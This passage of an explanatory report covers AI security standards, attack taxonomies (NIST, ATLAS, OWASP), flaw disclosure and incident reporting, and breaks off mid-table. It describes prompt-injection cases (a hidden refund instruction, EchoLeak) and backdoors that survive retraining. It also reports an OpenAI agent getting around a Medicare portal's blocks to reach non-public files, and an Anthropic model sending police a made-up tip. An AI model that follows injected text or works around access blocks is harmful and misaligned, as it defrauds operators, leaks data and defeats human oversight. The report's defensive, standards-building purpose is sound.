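# Security by design for AI systems: how industry and government try to agree on robustness standards

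## What makes a machine learning system hard to secure

Machine learning is a kind of AI in which a computer finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Almost all AI in current use works this way, according to *Machine learning principles*, a guide from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It sorts spam, feeds into credit scores, helps doctors read X-rays and runs chatbots. These systems have the security problems of any other software, plus some of their own. An attacker can exploit the data a model learned from or the inputs it receives, and often no patch will fully fix the weakness. Companies and governments are trying to agree on names for these attacks and on what makers and operators should do about them. Much of that effort is called "secure by design", meaning that the maker builds in protection from the first design decision and takes responsibility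 for it, instead of leaving it to customers or later patches.

### The parts of a system, and who can reach them

A shop might use a language model (a model trained on large amounts of text to predict how text continues) as a refund assistant that reads customers' e-mails, looks up their orders and can issue refunds. Because it has tools and can act as well as answer, it counts as an AI agent. An attacker could send the shop an e-mail that looks like a complaint about a broken kettle but also contains an instruction, perhaps in white letters on a white background, to pay the refund into the attacker's account.

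The model is only one component of this assistant, and an attacker has a different way in at each part.

| Part | In the refund assistant | How an attacker reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text from the web, then perhaps the shop's old e-mails and replies | Puts material where the developer will collect it |
| Training process | The code that adjusts the model until it makes fewer errors | Tampers with that code, or with a library it depends on |
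| Weights | The numbers that training leaves behind, which hold what the model has learned | Offers a doctored model for download, or copies a good one |
| Prompts | The shop's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), followed by the customer's message | Writes a message |
| Connected tools and sources | The order database, the returns policy, the refund function | Edits a document the model will look up, or steers the model into misusing a tool |
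| Surrounding software | Mail server, logins, payment system | Breaks in the usual way |

Some of this access is cheap, and writing to a refund assistant is free. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that publishers sometimes release a training set as a list of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace their content.

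The parts also belong to different people. An outside company (the developer) almost certainly trained the model, a second may have adapted it, and the shop (the system operator, which deploys and maintains the assistant) wrote a system prompt and connected the order database. Security problems can pass from one company to the next. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, survived in a model after its new owners trained it further for their own use, and even after additional safety training.

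### The main attacks

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input to a model already in use so that the model gets it wrong. In the classic case, an attacker alters a stop sign so that a vision model takes it for a speed limit sign. A dishonest customer of the shop could doctor a photo of an intact kettle so that the model detects a crack.

In data poisoning, an attacker plants malicious material in the training data to change what the model learns, either making it worse in general or installing a backdoor for later use.

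An attacker can steal a model by breaking in and copying its files, or by sending it many well-chosen queries and using the answers to estimate its weights or build a working copy. Similar queries can reveal that a particular person's record was in the training data. They can also extract pieces of that data, which is a privacy problem if it includes customers' letters.

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is "indirect" when the text is hidden in material that the model reads while working for someone else, as with the kettle e-mail, which the assistant reads while working for the shop. The attack succeeds because the model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's words as one run of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form.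 Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Language models have no equally reliable separation. Developers can train a model to rank some sources of instructions above others, or label untrusted text, but both are partial remedies. The damage can also extend beyond one refund, since a hostile e-mail could instruct an assistant with access to the address book to forward the message to every contact.

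### No faulty line to correct

If the refund assistant were an ordinary program that paid the wrong account because a programmer forgot a check, someone could add the check and ship a patch, which would fix the problem for every shop that installed it. In *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) write that many security professionals think of vulnerabilities this way, but argue that machine learning rarely fits the pattern. Data shaped the model's behaviour, so there is seldom a local mistake to fix, and no single weight makes the model follow strangers' instructions. An NCSC research lead, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*, said that software security depends on understanding how a component works well enough to test it for weaknesses, and that this understanding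 is hard to get with machine learning.

A developer can retrain the model. In adversarial training, people construct attacks and train the model to handle them properly. Lohn and Hoffman give a discouraging early example from image recognition, the winning entry in a competition to fix this weakness. Its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, the extra training took over a billion images, and the same kinds of alteration still fooled it more than half the time.

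Those numbers are old, and the methods have improved since, but they haven't solved the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a crowd-sourcing project that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and concludes that attackers consistently come up with new ones. For prompt injection in particular, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compiled developers' own test results for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The success rate was gradually falling, but an attacker with ten tries, which could be as little as ten e-mails, still got through about half the time. Newer models may well do better.

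Retraining can also move a weakness instead of removing it. Lohn and Hoffman describe a defence that stops attackers from altering an image to hide a tank but may make it easier to get a model to detect a tank that isn't there, though they call the evidence for this early. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* summarises later experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics. This is only indirect evidence about repairs, because the researchers were adding a harmful behaviour rather than fixing one. But it shows that a change aimed at one behaviour can affect others, which is a risk for developers who patch a model by retraining it.

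A model can also be vulnerable when no attacker has planted anything in it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, defines "natural vulnerabilities" in clean models as input features that, when altered, change the model's output even though the correct answer stays the same. Checking where a model came from won't detect these vulnerabilities. For example, a model that sorts aerial photographs by type of facility might classify the same facility differently because an incidental detail in the photograph has changed.

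Vassilev and colleagues report that the machine learning algorithms in wide use have no security proofs comparable to those in cryptography, where designers can sometimes prove an algorithm secure under stated conditions. They also report that theorists have begun to prove limits on what some popular defences can achieve. Detecting a doctored input is hard too, because it is equivalent to classifying that input robustly. Developers therefore adopt defences that seem to work, and drop them when someone breaks them.

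Ordinary software is also hard to secure, so the difference is one of degree. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that conventional security has its own long-lived, unpatchable flaws, and that the industry copes by blocking known exploits, making attacks harder and adding layers of defence. Lohn and Hoffman mention Spectre and Meltdown, two hardware flaws whose fixes came slowly and made computers run slower. They also thought in 2022 that attacks on machine learning were less useful in practice than they looked in the laboratory, because a pattern painted on a missile launcher, for example, has to fool the camera in every frame and from every angle. That argument is fair for images but applies poorly to prompt injection, where the attacker writes a paragraph of plain English and can keep trying new ones.

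### Robustness, security and safety

People use these three words loosely, but the refund assistant example shows how they differ. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep behaving correctly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. A robust model reads the kettle e-mail and ignores the hidden instruction.

Security is a property of the whole system. Security engineers usually ask whether an attacker can read secret information, change what the system does, or stop it from working. A shop's AI assistant can be secure against refund theft even if its model is easy to trick, as long as the payment software only refunds the card used for the purchase. Even with a very robust model, the system can be insecure if the password to the order database is easy to guess.

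Safety is about harm, whether or not there is an attacker. An assistant that tells a customer to keep using a kettle with a frayed cable is unsafe, even though nobody attacked it. Security agencies sometimes use the word more narrowly, so readers may need to check which sense a document intends. A footnote in the secure-by-design guidance, for example, limits "safety" to protecting customers from malicious cyber activity.

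### Where "secure by design" comes from

Security by design is an old idea in software engineering. The version that AI guidance now cites dates from 13 April 2023, when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and nine other agencies from seven countries issued *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (CISA, 2023). The agencies complained that software makers sold flawed products, fixed them afterwards, and left customers to apply the fixes at their own expense. On 16 October, CISA (2023) announced an expanded edition with more partners, including agencies from Japan, South Korea, Israel and Singapore. The expanded edition sets out three principles.

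The first principle in CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* asks manufacturers to take ownership of customer security outcomes. They should harden their products, include features such as security logs at no extra charge, and ship products with the safe settings switched on, much as carmakers include seat belts. This edition also asks manufacturers to measure what happens to customers in the field rather than their own effort. When a flaw turns up, they should eliminate the whole class of flaw instead of the one instance.

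The second principle is radical transparency and accountability. Manufacturers should publish their threat models (who might attack what, and how), complete records of their vulnerabilities with root causes, and a list of each product's components, which for AI should include data and models. They should also promise legal protection to outsiders who test their products in good faith. CISA and its partners acknowledge the objection that this information could help attackers, but reply that attackers already succeed without it. The NCSC, which co-signed the guidance, is more cautious about models. It advises weighing each disclosure, because outsiders who know which open model a company built on can develop an attack on the original and use it against the company's version.

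The third principle is to lead from the top. Technical staff alone rarely have the power to delay a launch, so a named senior executive is responsible for the security programme, and the company treats security as a business goal with money and promotions tied to it.

CISA and its partners state that all three principles apply to AI systems, though some of the detailed practices may need adapting. Two CISA officials, Lai and Spring, had already made this case that August in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They argue that AI is a type of software and that its engineers have been skipping routine precautions, such as making sure that a model file can't run hostile code when opened. They accept that doctored inputs remain a separate problem even with those precautions. But an attacker who wants to change a model's output can also do so by breaking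 into the server it runs on, so defences against doctored inputs matter mainly once the routine precautions are in place.

This is sensible, but the first principle moves responsibility towards the maker, while Lohn and Hoffman expected machine learning to push it towards the user because makers can't fix their models. "Eliminate the whole class of flaw" is good advice for SQL injection but, for now, close to impossible to follow for prompt injection. The principles are still workable if they apply to the whole product and not to the model alone. CISA and its partners ask for reasonable protection and concede that secure-by-design products will still have vulnerabilities. No vendor can promise the shop a model that ignores every hostile e-mail, but it can ship the assistant with a refund function that refuses to pay into new accounts and with logs that show what the assistant did.

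### Law, standards, guidance, taxonomies

The documents in this field look alike but differ greatly in legal force. A law, such as the EU's AI Act, binds everyone it covers, and breaking it has legal consequences. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. Nobody has to follow it, but a company that does is presumed to comply with the law the standard covers.

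A voluntary standard that is not harmonised sets out precise requirements but does not give the same legal protection as one that is. One example is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) from ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the drafting rules forbid "must" except in quotations. ETSI adopted the text on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Its official title is "European Standard", but that does not by itself make it a harmonised one.

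Guidance, such as the principles published by CISA and the NCSC, is advice. The NCSC warns that its principles are neither a checklist nor a way to grade a system. A taxonomy classifies attacks and defines terms for them, without telling anyone what to do. Vassilev and colleagues wrote NIST's taxonomy partly so that standards could draw on it, and add that it creates no legal requirement and no legal defence. ETSI's standard lists the 2023 edition among its references, although the 2025 edition had been out for almost nine months when the standard was adopted.

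## Shared names for attacks and shared records of flaws

If the kettle e-mail works and the shop loses money, the shop will want to know whether anyone has seen the trick before, and other shops will want to hear about it. They can learn this only if people use the same name for the attack and record the flaw where others can find it. Most of the names come from three catalogues: NIST's taxonomy, the ATLAS knowledge base from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, and the top-ten lists from the volunteer group OWASP. The system for recording flaws is much older. Security specialists built it for ordinary software, and it does not suit AI flaws well.

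### NIST's taxonomy

Six people from government, academia and business wrote the 2025 edition: Apostol Vassilev of NIST, Alina Oprea of Northeastern University, Maia Hamin of what was then the US AI Safety Institute, Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson of the networking company Cisco, and Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks along five axes. The dishonest customer from the previous section, who doctors a photo of an intact kettle, is a simple case to try them on:

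- The type of AI system. Predictive AI sorts or scores things, while generative AI produces text, images or other content. A model that only decides whether a kettle has a crack is predictive.
- The stage at which the attack happens. Poisoning happens during training. The customer sends the photo to a finished model, so this attack happens at deployment.
- The attacker's goal. An attacker may want to stop the system from working (availability), make it give wrong results (integrity) or get information out of it (privacy). Generative AI has a further category, misuse, for people who want to get round a developer's restrictions on harmful requests. The customer wants a wrong result.
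- What the attacker controls. For predictive AI there are six possibilities: part of the training data, the labels on that data, the model itself, the source code, the inputs to the finished model, and the ability to send it queries. The customer controls an input.
- What the attacker knows. In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the model, and in a black-box attack almost nothing. Gray-box attacks lie in between. The customer has probably never seen the model, which makes this a black-box attack.

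Vassilev and colleagues describe black-box attacks as the realistic ones. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system would cope with the worst possible attacker.

Each attack also has a number, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. Model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model rather than its data, has three numbers, depending on whether the attacker wants to break the model, wants to steer it, or comes in through a supplier. Indirect prompt injection has only one number, which appears under three different goals. Anyone who counts incidents by number will therefore split model poisoning into three categories but count all indirect prompt injections together, whatever the attacker's goal.

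Some of the terms will also confuse security staff. They would call the theft of a model's weights a breach of confidentiality, but Vassilev and colleagues classify it as a "privacy" attack because machine learning researchers use that term.

The split between predictive and generative AI is getting harder to maintain. The index lists evasion only under predictive AI, but a shop today might well give the kettle photo to the same language model that writes its replies. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that people use generative models for predictive tasks.

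For each class of attack, the taxonomy also covers the known defences and their limits. Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on what the system is for. They also leave out ordinary break-ins, which older taxonomies cover, and failures that involve no attacker. The shop can look up the type of attack used in the kettle e-mail and find out what other people have tried, but it won't find a defence that works without continued attention.

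### ATLAS

In October 2020 Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a chart of the ways people attack machine learning systems. MITRE developed it into ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) the following year. It modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of how attackers behave in ordinary computer networks, which many security teams already knew. Of the 16 tactics in the October 2021 version of ATLAS, 14 came directly from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021).

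A tactic is something the attacker wants to achieve at a particular point in an attack, such as getting in, avoiding detection or doing damage. A technique is a way of achieving it, and some techniques have sub-techniques. Mitigations are countermeasures to particular techniques. Case studies describe an attack step by step and match the steps to techniques, so a reader can look up a technique and find the attacks that used it.

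ATLAS depends on submissions. Someone who submits an incident breaks it down into steps and tries to match each step to a known technique. If none fits, they can propose a new one. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now publishes updates every month and has a faster "rapid response" format for major events. An anonymous reference page, *MITRE ATLAS*, describes what seems to be an example, an investigation dated 9 February 2026 into attacks involving the AI agent OpenClaw. The investigation identified seven new techniques, and the exposure of OpenClaw control panels became a numbered case study.

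ATLAS has grown since 2021, and sources count its contents differently. It had 30 techniques and 15 case studies in October 2021. By September 2025 it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The data file that MITRE (2026) released in late May has 16 tactics and 101 techniques. The training company EC-Council counts 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques, as well as 35 mitigations and 57 case studies.

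MITRE (2023) bases ATLAS on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, people who attack a system in order to test it, so EC-Council's description of the case studies as "real-world" is slightly too broad. In one of the real attacks, attackers fooled a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system, causing losses of over $77 million. Other techniques have worked only in a laboratory. In September 2025 MITRE started to label each technique with the strength of the evidence for it. The lowest grade, "feasible", means that somebody has made the technique work in a research setting. This label is very useful to organizations with small security budgets, which can leave those techniques for later.

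### OWASP's top tens

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is best known for its list of the top ten security risks in web applications. In August 2023 it published a similar list for applications built on language models. Volunteers proposed 43 risks and voted in several rounds until ten were left. Prompt injection ranked first, and did so again in the 2025 edition. That edition also includes "excessive agency", which means that a model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires.

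A separate top ten for AI agents followed in December 2025. Its first two entries are "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do, and "tool misuse and exploitation".

Voting was probably the sensible way to rank the risks in 2023, when hardly anyone had good data on incidents. But experts' votes reflect how worried they are about a risk, which may not match how often it occurs. OWASP's list for web applications relies mostly on test results from real applications. A company using the language-model list shouldn't assume that the third risk is more common or more expensive than the seventh.

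### The kettle e-mail in all three

| | NIST's taxonomy | ATLAS | OWASP's lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an entry describes | An attack, grouped by the attacker's goal | One step that an attacker takes | A risk in an application |
| White text in the e-mail | No separate entry | Prompt obfuscation | No separate entry |
| The assistant follows the hidden instruction | Indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015 | LLM prompt injection, indirect | Prompt injection; agent goal hijack |
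| The assistant pays the attacker | Integrity violation | AI agent tool invocation | Excessive agency; tool misuse |
| The shop is out of pocket | No separate entry | External harms, financial | No separate entry |

All three catalogues have an entry for prompt injection, and the names are similar enough that a developer and a shop could discuss it without confusion. It's less clear whether this injection is "indirect". The assistant works for the shop, so the customer can be seen as an outsider whose e-mail it processes, which would make the attack indirect. But the customer is also the person the assistant is talking to, which makes the attack look direct. NIST has a separate number for each kind and ATLAS has a separate sub-technique, but OWASP puts both under one entry, so its users don't have to choose between them.

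A label can also determine who has to fix the problem. If the shop files the theft under prompt injection, it will probably complain to the model's developer, who can make the trick less likely to work but can't rule it out. If it files the theft under excessive agency, it has to ask why an assistant that reads strangers' e-mails can pay money into any account they name. The shop can fix that itself, probably within a week. An incident form that allows only one category will hide one of these two remedies.

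Mismatches also make incident statistics hard to compare. The same theft counts as one attack in NIST's index, four techniques in ATLAS and as many as four entries across the two OWASP lists, so two industry reports on the same hundred incidents could list different leading causes. Mismatches could also mislead buyers. A supplier might truthfully tell the shop that it has tested for prompt injection, even if its tests covered only instructions that a user types into the chat window and not attacks like the kettle e-mail.

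Translation tables between the catalogues help. The anonymous ATLAS page reports a mapping to all ten of OWASP's agent categories. But a mapping can't be one-to-one when one catalogue lists steps and another lists risks. Two of MITRE's own catalogues now overlap too. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced a new version of ATT&CK on 13 October with more techniques that focus on AI. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security news site, reported that these include prompt injection. A security team that records a prompt injection now has to choose between two MITRE catalogues before it considers those from NIST or OWASP.

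### Is one vocabulary worth having?

In *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), software consultants at Thoughtworks write from experience that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. Vassilev and colleagues make a similar case from the research side, where machine learning and security specialists use noticeably different terms. Shared terms also let people who write requirements cite definitions instead of inventing their own, as ETSI's standard already does with NIST's taxonomy.

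The best argument for shared names may be that a named technique can become a test that anyone can run. MITRE's free tool Caldera replays known attacks against a network so that defenders can see which ones get through. Cunningham and Dotter describe code, planned for public release, that does the same for prompt injection against a company chatbot and lets the tester swap in different models. Two companies that run it can compare their results, which they can't do if each defines prompt injection differently.

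The obvious objection to catalogues is that they always lag behind the technology. NIST's taxonomy of March 2025 has less than a page on the security of AI agents. ATLAS added its set of agent techniques that September, and OWASP published its agent list in December. By then companies were already selling agents to the public. MITRE's monthly updates should shorten the delay for ATLAS, but they don't help a standard that cites an old edition of another document, as ETSI's does.

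A subtler problem is that catalogues favour whatever is easy to name. The best evidence comes from criminals who use AI rather than from attacks on AI. Anthropic took 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 and matched their activity to techniques listed in ATT&CK. It found 482 different sub-techniques, so the catalogue covered much of what the attackers did, but its labels were poor at identifying the dangerous ones. According to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Higher-risk attackers often differed in the point in the attack at which they used AI. Anthropic concluded that ATT&CK doesn't fully capture what makes attackers with AI dangerous, in particular AI's ability to chain many steps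 together.

The study covers only people whom Anthropic caught and had enough detail about. Still, catalogues of attacks on AI systems could easily have the same problem, because a list of separate steps has no natural place to record that an attack went through all of them in four minutes without a human.

The coverage of ATLAS also depends on who submits attacks. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 companies for the latest round of work on it, five of them large banks, and MITRE developed the September 2025 agent techniques with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. These companies see a lot of attacks, so it makes sense to ask them. But hospitals, schools and small shops see different ones, and if nobody submits an attack, readers can't tell from ATLAS that it is missing.

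On balance, the catalogues are well worth having for talking about attacks but much less reliable as a checklist. The shop would be wrong to conclude that it's safe because it has gone through all ten items. Agreement on terms is also incomplete. NIST had already published an AI taxonomy when it held a workshop on its planned "Cyber AI Profile", a guide to applying its general cybersecurity framework to AI. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile"* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) still lists the need for a consistent taxonomy among the workshop's main themes.

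### What happens when someone reports a flaw

Suppose a friendly researcher finds the kettle trick before a thief does. With ordinary software, the standard practice is for the researcher to tell the maker in private and for the two to agree on a date for going public, which leaves time to write a patch. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) says a company should have a written policy for this, covering what testing it allows, where to send reports, when details may be published, and a promise of legal protection for people who follow the rules. More researchers are contacting companies uninvited because AI helps them find flaws faster.

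The flaw then gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a public identifier whose record names the product and the affected versions. A second catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), provides the type of mistake. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10. System operators look up the number and install the fixed version.

Flaws in AI products can be recorded in the CVE list, as other software flaws are. In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, the record of a flaw in its Copilot office assistant that researchers at Aim Security had named EchoLeak. An attacker could send an employee an e-mail with hidden instructions, and Copilot could later leak company data without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

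That worked because one company ran the whole product and could block the route the data escaped through. The model inside may still follow hidden instructions. When the flaw is in the model's behaviour itself, every stage of the process gets harder.

The first difficulty is finding the right person to tell, since up to three companies may have helped build the assistant. If the trick works because of how the model behaves in general, it probably also works on products built by the model developer's other customers, and the researcher has no way of knowing who they are.

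Then the recipient has to reproduce the problem. An ordinary bug generally recurs under the same conditions, but a language model can answer the same e-mail differently on different days. A developer who tries the attack twice and sees nothing may therefore close the report. A useful report would need to include the exact model version, the system prompt, the connected tools, and the number of attempts and successes.

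The next step is the CVE record, which lists the affected and fixed versions. The developer might retrain the model on the researcher's e-mail and release a version that ignores it, but a reworded e-mail may still get through. It is then unclear whether this is the same flaw, still open, or a new flaw that needs its own number. Giving every wording its own number would make the list endless, but if all wordings share one number, nobody can ever mark the flaw as fixed.

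The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) gives names to the mistakes that lead to security flaws. CWE-1427, for example, covers software that fails to keep untrusted input from acting as instructions to a language model. But it has no reliable remedy, unlike SQL injection (CWE-89).

Severity scores account poorly for both the odds and the context. In CVSS version 3.1, the scorer picks a value for each of several properties of the flaw, and a formula turns those values into a number. The kettle e-mail arrives over the internet, its sender needs no account, and no employee has to click on anything. If the scorer rates the damage to integrity as high, with no loss of confidentiality or availability, the flaw scores 7.5, which counts as "high".

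But the scorer also has to rate the attack's complexity as low or high, where high means that success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. Scorers could reasonably disagree about a trick that works one time in ten. One might rate its complexity as high because each attempt depends on luck, which lowers the score to 5.9, or "medium". Another might rate it as low because e-mails are free and the attacker can send thirty of them.

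The context makes an even larger difference. If the assistant can also be tricked into sending out the whole customer list, the score rises to 9.1. If the same model runs in a chatbot with no tools or secrets, where the worst outcome is a silly reply to the person who tricked it, the score is zero. The model and its weakness are the same in every case, so a developer can't give the model one meaningful score. Each operator has to work out its own, and a small shop won't do that.

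### Telling everyone else

After an attack succeeds, other people need to hear about it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for the largest AI developers, distinguishes two ways of doing this in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its slides for a NIST workshop in May. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among companies, researchers, governments and civil society, meant for learning and prevention. Incident reporting is a formal notification to an authority about an event that meets some threshold. Companies may prefer information sharing because it carries less risk of embarrassment. MITRE has been working on protected or anonymous ways to report attacks.

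Both raise the question of what counts as an incident. McGregor, whose slides at the same workshop dealt with an AI incident database, divided events into accidents, security incidents in which the AI system is the target, and misuse. The lines between these categories are not always clear. If someone talks a chatbot into giving instructions for a crime, that is misuse. But if the developer had installed guardrails to refuse the request, the person has also broken through a protection, and McGregor would count it as a security incident. By that logic, the category of the same conversation depends on whether the developer had installed any protection.

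Participants at a 2025 meeting in Athens had similar complaints. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) found that definitions of an AI incident are inconsistent and unclear, that people detect incidents too late, and that it's hard to give companies a reason to disclose them.

### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how long this can take. In an internal OpenAI test in June 2026, an AI agent had to find information about public spending on medicine. Some of that information was on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the portal repeatedly blocked the agent, but the agent got around the blocks and reached non-public files.

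The agent first got into the portal on 18 June. OpenAI noticed in August, while searching its records for misbehaving models. On 10 September, 84 days after the first access, it e-mailed a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff checked that mailbox once a day, and it received a fair number of hoaxes. Five days later the agency told the national cyber security centre. The prime minister told the public in the last week of September.

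The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records, and described the material the agent did reach as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Investigators were still looking into a claim that the agent had also written files to an internal server. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese calling the situation "obviously unacceptable".

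Most of the delay came in two parts. For six to ten weeks nobody knew about the breach, because OpenAI hadn't looked and the government's own systems had missed it. Albanese said the investigation would examine the government's failure to detect it as well. OpenAI then found out but didn't immediately tell the Australians, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later, though some checking is reasonable because a false alarm to a foreign government would be embarrassing. Albanese said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted that the company's procedures had fallen short. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on e-mails and texts that reveal delays within the Australian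 government too.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, lists two more cases from 2026, which show that OpenAI isn't the only slow company. A made-up tip that an Anthropic model sent to the police in Philadelphia went unnoticed for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. Mitiga sells security products, so it has an interest in making such incidents sound bad, but the Australian dates are not in dispute.

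The existing records also don't fully cover the incident. The weak spot in the portal is an ordinary flaw that Services Australia can fix in the usual way. The model's tendency to work around a block while seeking an answer has no CVE number and no obvious place to get one. NIST's taxonomy doesn't cover it because nobody was attacking the model. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA filled part of this gap in October 2026 with voluntary practices. These introduce the term "SI control incident" for cases in which the agent itself is the source of the problem, a definition that excludes prompt injection.

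### What NIST plans to repair

More than 400 people attended NIST's workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026. The agency's slides, *AI Incident Management*, proposed two lines of work, one on attacks against AI systems and the other on misuse and malfunction. NIST Internal Report 8621, published later that year, summarises the discussion and sets out a plan based on it.

The main item is an update to Special Publication 800-61, NIST's guide to handling computer security incidents. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, which would include the kettle e-mail. A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that could cause harm. The Medicare incident could arguably go in either, because it involved both a security breach of the portal and an unintended action by OpenAI's agent.

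Other items on the list address the weak points in a flaw report more directly. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* says participants asked for common formats for documenting incidents, consistent terms for classifying them, and better ways to preserve evidence, because investigators often can't get a model to repeat what it did. Ordinary monitoring covers networks, devices and logins, and may not detect anything unusual when a model follows a hidden instruction. NIST therefore plans to look at what AI systems should log and how organisations pass technical evidence to each other.

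Participants also wanted contracts to settle some of this in advance, with clauses on notification, audits and evidence. Without them, a shop that buys its AI assistant from a reseller may find after an attack that the reseller, a cloud company or the model's developer holds the records and doesn't have to share them. Such clauses are a good idea, but a government department has far more power to demand them than a shop does.

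More logging also puts customers' privacy at risk. The prompts and outputs that an investigator needs may include customers' addresses and complaints, and the longer a company keeps them, the more a thief can steal. Workshop participants raised this conflict but didn't resolve it.

If NIST does everything on the list, a report about a model's behaviour could contain enough detail for someone else to check it, and there would be a recognised place to send it. None of this will produce a patch for prompt injection, and it isn't meant to. MeriTalk notes that the plan has no deadlines, and the scope may still change as people comment on it.

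### "Super Intelligence"

The full title of Report 8621 is *NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management*, but the workshop was about AI when it took place in May. On 29 September, after the workshop and before the report, President Trump issued Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

Under the executive order, federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley explains the details in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence” and Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes*. Statutes, existing regulations, contracts and older documents keep the old terms for now. The new term covers everything in the existing legal definition of AI: any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions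 towards goals set by people. The president's science adviser is to propose a new definition for Congress to consider. Until Congress acts, the scope of federal law stays the same.

Agencies have already started renaming their AI organizations. The NIST center where Maia Hamin helped write the taxonomy in early 2025 was then the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in under two years. The NSA has a Super Intelligence Security Center. MeriTalk places one of NIST's working groups in the "NIST AI Consortium", while ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* places it in the "NIST SI Consortium".

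The order's new term is at best a nuisance for a vocabulary that several countries are supposed to share. Wiley's lawyers warn of trouble if federal terms diverge from those in international standards, industry practice and state laws. NIST's 2025 taxonomy and ETSI's standard both use "AI". A search for "AI incident" could now miss a US document on the subject because the document uses "SI incident" instead. Outside the US government, "superintelligence" usually means a machine far more capable than any human, so a British or Japanese reader might think an "SI incident" involved such a machine, when under the order's definition it could involve a spam filter.

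So far only the name of the field has changed. "Prompt injection" and "data poisoning" mean what they meant before, and a translator can replace "SI" with "AI" without losing any meaning. That would no longer work if Congress adopted a definition of SI with a different scope from the AI definition it replaced, because American and foreign documents could then cover different systems.

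## How AI security standards are written, and by whom

ETSI's baseline standard for AI security began as advice from government cybersecurity agencies. That advice became a European Standard after about two years and three more versions, with different people contributing to each.

### One text in four versions

| Text | Who drafted it | Who could comment | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, November 2023 | The UK's NCSC and the US agency CISA, with partner agencies | Companies and researchers whom the agencies invited | The agencies that signed it |
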